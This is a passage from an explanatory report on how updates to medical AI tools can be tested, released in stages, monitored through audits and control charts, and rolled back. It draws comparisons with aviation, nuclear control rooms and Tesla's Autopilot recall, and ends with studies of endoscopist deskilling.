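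This method's strength is that it tests how people work together. One operator might miss an alarm that a colleague would catch, or a supervisor might persuade a colleague to ignore a correct alarm, much as the nurse in Festor's simulation changed two physicians' minds.

Its weakness is the small sample, as with the FDA's groups of 15. A test with six crews has a 74% chance of revealing a problem that affects one crew in five, but it can't measure a small change in an error rate.

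### Tesla's driver-attention alerts

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road constantly. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating it in 2021 after 11 reports of Teslas hitting parked emergency vehicles, according to Fortune (2024). NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse seemed to play a part. It concluded that Autopilot's controls and warnings were sometimes insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision.

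Tesla issued a recall in December 2023 and sent owners a software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists the five changes in the update.

| Problem | Tesla's change |
|---|---|
| Drivers may not know which functions are on | An optional setting activates Autopilot with one pull of the stalk. If the driver then overrides the steering, cruise control switches off too, so the car slows noticeably |
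| Drivers can use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention requirements near traffic controls, such as traffic lights |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot starts | More monitoring in the first moments |
| Drivers stop paying attention later | A one-week suspension of Autopilot after three or five forced disengagements |
| Alerts are too small and too low | Larger text, higher on the screen, on Model 3 and Model Y |

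The changes rested on the assumption that stricter monitoring and more visible alerts would make drivers watch the road. NHTSA opened an inquiry in April 2024 into whether the remedy worked. By early May it had counted 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. In nine, the car hit something or someone in its path. In six, the car lost grip, and in the other five, the driver had accidentally overridden the steering, which left cruise control on.

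These crashes show that the update did not prevent every crash of the kinds NHTSA had investigated, but their number alone can't show whether it made such crashes less frequent. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla how many miles drivers had covered using Autopilot with and without the update. If, for example, there were 60 crashes in a billion miles without it and 20 in 500 million miles with it, the rate would have fallen from six to four per 100 million miles. Even then, a change in the weather or in where people used Autopilot might explain the difference.

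NHTSA also asked for weekly counts of the warnings drivers received to keep their hands on the wheel. Like override rates, these counts are ambiguous, because they could rise if monitoring became stricter or if drivers paid less attention.

In the regulator's own tests with the cabin camera obscured, testers could not identify any difference in when the series of warnings began before and after the update. The tests measured the car's behaviour, not how drivers responded to the warnings. But a driver who covered the camera would apparently get no earlier warning than before, so there is little reason to expect that driver to pay more attention.

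The single-pull setting, part of the remedy, was off by default on cars that received the update. Drivers could switch it on or off, even while driving, but some never used it. In Fortune's article, Koopman, an outside safety expert, questioned why Tesla had not turned it on and doubted that much analysis had gone into proving that the changes would improve safety.

Tesla later altered the sensitivity and timing of the extra monitoring after activation. It also released updates aimed at reducing crashes on wet roads and in high-speed turn lanes. Because these changes came so close together, a fall in crashes would be hard to attribute to any one of them.

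In the letter, NHTSA asked how Tesla had validated the changes, including whether it had evaluated them with human participants, and whether it had predicted how many crashes they would prevent. These are sensible questions for a revalidation, but NHTSA asked them after Tesla had released the update. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and a software remedy does not need NHTSA's approval before release.

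By January 2026, Tesla had installed the remedy on 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 vehicles, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure does not measure whether drivers pay more attention. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion about the remedy by October 2026.

CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* reports that in March 2026 NHTSA upgraded a separate investigation of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable driver-assistance system, and expanded it to about 3.2 million vehicles. The investigation examines whether the system recognises poor visibility and warns drivers appropriately, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

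China's regulator has since rejected one of the ways Tesla measured attention. According to Gulf News' *Tesla's China recall*, cars there relied largely on detecting small forces on the steering wheel, which can't show whether the driver is looking at the road. A 2026 recall of 2.74 million cars adds monitoring by the cabin camera. Some Chinese drivers had already used plastic doll heads to deceive camera-based systems, so the camera monitoring needs testing with drivers who are trying to evade it, because testing only cooperative volunteers would overstate its reliability.

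### Europe's proposals for AI in aviation

In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a proposal for AI trustworthiness, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, and invited comments until February 2026. The proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that works with them as a team, and includes guidance on human factors. EASA planned a further proposal to apply it to particular parts of aviation, so the notice did not itself create binding requirements for pilots' or controllers' AI tools.

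The proposal builds on a 2024 EASA concept paper, which sets objectives for explaining an AI system's output, sharing tasks between people and AI, and managing the errors that can arise between them. For example, the developer of an AI tool that suggests a diversion airport would have to consider whether pilots could understand the suggestion in time and recover if it was wrong.

The 2024 paper covers only models that stop learning before approval. Retraining a model would therefore change the approved design, and the developer would have to show that the model was still safe. The regulator could then ask for new evidence about users. It is less clear whether the regulator would require a new test with pilots if retraining left the display unchanged. The rules for medical devices have the same gap.

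### What medical AI could adopt

The cases differ in what the testers examined, whose behaviour they observed and whether the results came early enough to affect a decision.

| Case | What the testers examined | Participants | Decision that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX, original MCAS | Response to stabiliser movement without the other alerts | Pilots in a simulator | FAA certification |
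| TCAS II version 7.1 | Avoidance logic in over eight million encounters | Simulated aircraft and pilots | Adoption of the new version |
| Nuclear control rooms under NUREG-0711 | The whole control room, in normal operation, failures and accidents | Complete operating crews | NRC acceptance of the design |
| Tesla recall | Crashes, and when warnings began with the camera obscured | Drivers on public roads, and NHTSA's testers | None before release |

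The nuclear approach comes closest to testing team performance before authorisation. Medical AI developers could use a smaller version of it for changes that affect several people at once. Suppose six ward teams, made up of two nurses and a doctor, each spend four hours in a simulation run by two staff. That takes 120 working hours, in addition to the cost of the simulator and of preparing the scenarios. The 80-doctor fracture study in the previous section would take about 300 hours of doctors' time. The simulation is cheaper but has too few teams to replace such a study.

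The 737 MAX suggests that either kind of test could be improved with little work by reproducing the cause of a failure and everything else that cause sets off. If a hospital's laboratory feed sends false values, the sepsis system may raise an alert at the same time as a kidney warning and a drug-dose warning. A test that shows nurses only the sepsis alert would be unrealistically easy. Adding the other alerts to a few scenarios might take an engineer several days. The main difficulty is finding out which alerts occur together, since they may come from different companies' products.

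TCAS shows the value of telling users exactly what to do, but this approach suits other systems only where one action is safe in almost every case. Levelling off briefly rarely endangers an aircraft, whereas the instruction "Give antibiotics" in a sepsis alert could harm a patient who has an allergy or no infection. "Take blood for a lactate test" would be safer because it commits the nurse to a check rather than a treatment. Changing the wording would take little work, but the developer would still have to test whether nurses followed the new instruction without thinking.

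Grading changes by risk, as the NRC does, would save money by reserving expensive tests for the changes that could do the most harm. A hospital without a risk model could start with how severe a mistake would be and how many patients it would affect. A new colour on a rarely used menu might need only a brief review, while a lower threshold for an alert that nurses see on every shift would need a test with nurses. The hospital should recheck its grading against incidents, because an apparently minor change can affect an important task.

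Tesla's recall is a reason to ask how people will respond before releasing an update, but waiting can also do harm. Suppose doctors read 5,000 X-rays a month with the fracture detector. They accept 12 false marks per 1,000 X-rays with version 1 and would accept eight with version 2 if their behaviour stayed the same. During a three-month delay for testing, they would then accept 60 more false marks than if they had switched immediately. If version 2 instead made doctors less careful, the same delay could prevent harm, and nobody would know which was true until the test was complete.

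## Releasing the update and monitoring its users

Suppose the developer of the fracture detector that failed its test adds a prompt asking doctors to confirm they have looked at the whole image, and the revised version passes. Doctors probably did look before they clicked during the test, but after three months of ordinary work, some may click out of habit. People in a test also know someone is watching, which can make them more careful than on a busy afternoon. A pass is therefore a reason to release the update cautiously and keep checking what users do with it.

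Live use can also expose technical faults that affect behaviour. Penda Health, a Kenyan chain of primary care clinics, introduced AI Consult, which uses a language model to check clinicians' decisions and give them feedback. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that staff who observed clinicians at work found that slow computer systems were delaying the feedback, a problem that testing had missed. Late advice may reach a clinician after she has made up her mind, so delays can change how she uses the advice as well as how long she waits.

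### Four steps, each with a stopping rule

Hospitals typically log the changes, test the new version, release it to a small group, monitor that group closely and then extend it to everyone, according to *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*. They also decide in advance what would trigger a rollback to the previous version. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) recommends that every step have acceptance criteria, a named clinical owner and a named technical owner. It warns that a successful silent run does not by itself justify showing the outputs to clinicians.

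The table applies this to the fracture detector in an invented group of 12 hospitals.

| Step | What happens | Example stopping rule |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running, two weeks | Version 2 processes live X-rays, but doctors see only version 1's output | Version 2 marks over 20% more or fewer X-rays than the test predicted |
| Limited group, four weeks | Ten doctors use version 2, and a second radiologist rereads their X-rays the same day | The doctors miss 18 or more of the first 40 fractures that version 2 leaves unmarked |
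| Staggered sites, four months | Three hospitals switch each month | Reading time rises by over 10% compared with hospitals still using version 1 |
| Full use | All 12 hospitals use version 2 | An audit finds that doctors miss more than 45% of unmarked fractures |

A British evaluation in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* began with silent running and used the results to choose the system's settings. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, cites research that found no formal guidance on silent trials in healthcare, so hospitals have to decide for themselves how long to run them.

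The limited group of ten doctors can reveal only large problems. In the example, doctors missed 30% of unmarked fractures with version 1, and version 2 would lose its advantage if they missed 45%. The rule would stop the release only about 3% of the time if the ten doctors still missed 30%, and little more than half the time if they missed 45%. The hospital learns more from talking to these doctors. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* recommends that clinicians stay easy to contact during a pilot and review corrections and overrides, in addition to following stopping rules.

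### What a staggered release can show

Comparing the months before an update with the months after it is the simplest way to measure its effect, but this can make an existing trend look like an effect of the update. Suppose doctors' median reading time falls by half a second a week, from 40 seconds in week 1 to 34.5 in week 12. The hospital then installs an update that doesn't affect speed, and the trend continues. The average for the next 12 weeks is six seconds lower than for the first 12, so the update appears to have saved time.

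An interrupted time series avoids this mistake by using many measurements on both sides of the update:

reading time = a + b × week + c × (0 before the update, 1 after it) + d × weeks since the update

Here a is the starting level, b is the existing trend, c is any sudden jump at the update and d is any change in the trend afterwards. In the example, b is −0.5 and both c and d are zero. If doctors gradually stopped checking the AI's output, c might be close to zero and d negative, a pattern that a short test would probably miss.

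This method still can't separate the update's effect from that of anything else that happened in the same week, such as a new staff rota. A staggered release can separate them if the other event affects every site. Suppose the share of wrong outputs that doctors accept rises from 20% to 26% at the first three hospitals to switch, and from 20% to 24% at the nine still waiting. A busy winter may explain the four-point rise common to both groups, which leaves about two points for the update. Researchers call a staggered release a stepped-wedge design when the hospitals switch in random order on fixed dates.

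A study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals shows why it helps to also monitor sites that haven't adopted a change. Detection of adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, rose by four percentage points at sites that adopted AI and fell slightly at the others, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. A before-and-after comparison at the adopting sites alone would therefore have slightly underestimated the AI's effect.

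Penda randomised clinicians instead of sites. In each clinic, half the clinicians saw AI Consult's alerts, while the tool ran silently for the other half. Penda could then compare how the two groups handled visits that triggered an alert, even though one group never saw the alerts. The same design would suit an update, although colleagues in the same clinic might tell each other about the new version.

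Both studies measured the introduction of an AI tool, not a change of version. Field reports on how users behave after an update seem rare. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many recommendations about ownership, reporting and retirement of AI models, but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire them in routine practice.

### What to tell users

A release note that promises "improved accuracy" does not help a doctor decide which outputs to check. A useful notice tells her where her mental model of the system is out of date. For the fracture detector, it might read:

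> Version 2 finds more fractures overall but misses 12 in 100 scaphoid fractures, up from 4. You will need to examine every wrist X-ray that has no mark, even if you rarely had to before. Version 2 makes fewer false marks on healed ribs.

The developer can take these figures from its comparison of old and new outputs. It should also mention any change to the alert threshold, the confidence scale or the timing of advice.

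Users sometimes notice an unannounced update. Mohanty and colleagues mention online discussions of apparent changes in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, and a backlash when updates changed how the chatbot Replika talked. A shift in which cases the AI gets wrong is much harder to see, and participants in their experiment did no better than chance at detecting an unannounced change of model.

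Published research offers little help in predicting what a notice will achieve. *Assessing Policy Updates* cites a study by Pareek and colleagues in which simply telling people that a model had been updated helped restore their trust after failures. It also cites Wang and colleagues, who found that changes in explanations affected how accurate and consistent people thought the AI was. Neither result shows that a notice helps users catch new errors. Restoring trust could be harmful if the updated AI makes errors where users were previously right to rely on it.

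Practice cases are a more promising remedy, because they let users see the new errors and the right answers together. Three screenshots are unlikely to be enough. In Li and Steyvers's experiment with coloured dots, participants needed dozens of trials with feedback to correct for misleading confidence scores, and reading an X-ray is harder. Most of the practice cases should still have correct outputs, or doctors may start to distrust all of the AI's advice. During a staggered release, half the hospitals could get the notice alone and the other half the notice with practice cases. Auditors could then measure the benefit by comparing how many errors each group catches.

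### Why an override chart can miss a serious change

A control chart plots a measure each week and shows whether it has moved further than chance would normally explain. Suppose a system produces 400 outputs a week and the hospital expects users to override 15% of them. The usual limits are three standard deviations either side of the expected rate:

limits = 15% ± 3 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 400) = 15% ± 5.4 points

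The hospital investigates any week in which the rate is below about 9.6% or above about 20.4%. If nothing has changed, the rate will fall outside these limits by chance in about three weeks out of 1,000.

In the earlier measurement example, users caught 60% of wrong outputs before the update and 40% after it. The override rate after the update was 13%, well inside the chart's limits. At a true rate of 13%, the chart would raise an alarm in about 2% of weeks, so the hospital would wait roughly a year for the first alarm. With 40 wrong outputs a week, users would accept 24 instead of 16, which adds about 400 accepted errors over the year.

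A cumulative sum chart (CUSUM) is more sensitive because it adds up small weekly deviations. With common settings, it would detect a steady fall from 15% to 13% in about nine weeks. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* demonstrates the method on a simulated warning system for low blood pressure. It charts the patients' measurements separately from how well those measurements predict the outcome, which helps a hospital work out whether its patients or the model's accuracy changed.

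Even an override chart that detected every change in the rate would not show the cause, because the rate can fall either when users accept more wrong outputs or when the AI makes fewer errors. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* also recommends monitoring the number of alerts, response times, reasons for overrides and later safety problems. These measures can suggest a cause, but the hospital has to find out which outputs were wrong to know how many wrong outputs users accept.

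### Auditing live decisions

An audit does this for a sample of real cases. Experts establish the right answer from a second reading or later test results, preferably without seeing the AI's output or the original decision. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* describes an audit of 300 overridden warnings about drugs that can damage the kidneys. The reviewers did not know how often each prescriber overrode warnings, and their agreement was excellent (a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect). But that audit examined only overrides. Auditors also have to sample accepted outputs to find wrong advice that users followed.

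If auditors check 100 randomly chosen outputs a week from the system above, they will find about 40 wrong outputs in four weeks. If users caught 16 of them, the estimated catch rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 25% to 55%, so the hospital could conclude that users no longer catch 60%. At three minutes per case, the audit would take 20 hours of expert time. Where the right answer depends on follow-up, as with interval cancers, the result would come much later.

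Some dangerous errors are so rare that a random audit may never include one. A hospital could plant errors in live work instead, but a planted "no fracture" result could send a patient home with a broken wrist, a risk the patient never agreed to. A planted false alarm could draw a nurse away from someone who needs her. Staff who know about the practice might also dismiss a real but surprising alert as another test.

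Airports use a safer version, in which software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tells the screener about the test as soon as she responds. A radiology department could similarly add archived X-rays with known answers and deliberately wrong AI readings to the work list, then intercept the doctor's report before it reaches anyone's medical record. One such case per 100 outputs would give 40 tests in ten weeks. The department should get ethical approval, tell staff that tests occur without saying when, and not use the results to punish individuals. The method still takes time from real patients. It also doesn't work on a ward, where a nurse can't examine an archived patient, so simulation is the better choice there.

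### Rolling back an update

A rollback can stop harm quickly, but it changes the system for its users a second time. In the comparison of two fracture detectors, the update made 60 new errors and fixed 110 old ones. Rolling back removes the 60 but restores the 110, which are new errors to doctors who have come to rely on version 2. Measured by compatibility score, the rollback is more disruptive than the update, scoring 740 / 850, or 0.87, compared with 0.925.

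Rolling back an update is also riskier once users have formed habits around it. A doctor who has relied on version 2's prompt to remind her to search the whole image may stop searching when the prompt disappears. Rolling back after three days is therefore safer than after six months, when few people remember where version 1 went wrong. Users need a notice of any rollback and, after long use of version 2, practice cases for version 1.

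Sometimes the old version is unavailable or also unsafe. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends suspending a system when it lacks the data it needs or its performance falls outside preset limits. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends testing the fallback before full release. If the fallback is to work without AI, the test has to include the users, because they may no longer work as they did before they had it.

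### Detection without AI after routine use

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports an American survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills. The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). The study covered four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to mark possible polyps. After that, the AI was on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

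The share of these examinations that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a difference of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 endoscopists were experienced and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

With AI, the rate was 25.3%. A trial that compared only examinations done after the AI was introduced would have shown a gain of about three points from using it, even though the rates with and without AI were both below the original 28.4%. The same could happen in a test of an update if the comparison group normally uses AI but works without it during the test.

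The study was observational, and several other explanations are possible:

- The number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Osmani, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggests that heavier workloads or tiredness could have lowered detection.
- Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The two groups of patients differed in sex and reasons for referral, though the fall persisted after adjustment for sex and age.
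- Centres with high initial rates had the largest falls, which could partly be a return to their usual level.
- Osmani doubts that doctors with an average of over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. They may have changed their habits instead.

All four centres introduced the AI within 19 days of each other. If two had waited until spring, the researchers could have checked whether detection also fell at centres that did not yet have it. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so the consequences for patients are also uncertain.

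Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
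| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before AI. For the experienced group, the confidence interval still includes a fall of about five points. The inexperienced group gained up to two years of practice during the study, which could have hidden a loss. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so any effect may fade once AI is removed. That would be reassuring for a permanent rollback, but less so for a one-day outage, when doctors have no time to readjust.

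A three-year Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), also found no decline in detection during examinations without AI. It was not randomised and took place at one centre. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a critical letter, notes that doctors in that study found invasive cancers at more than twice the rate without AI as with it. The letter suggests that AI may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. If so, the overall detection rate is a poor measure of how well doctors keep their skills.

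Some lost skills may not matter, but a hospital that plans to fall back on doctors working without AI still needs them to be able to do that work. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls fearing that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery would be unable to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Technology later made opening the abdomen unnecessary in many of these cases.

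In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular work or simulation with the AI switched off. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials. Meanwhile, a hospital can measure unaided performance before installing an update, to have a baseline in case it later needs to switch the AI off. Where the AI helps, as it did for the inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists, practising without it on real patients means finding fewer polyps. Radiologists can avoid this problem by practising on archived images.
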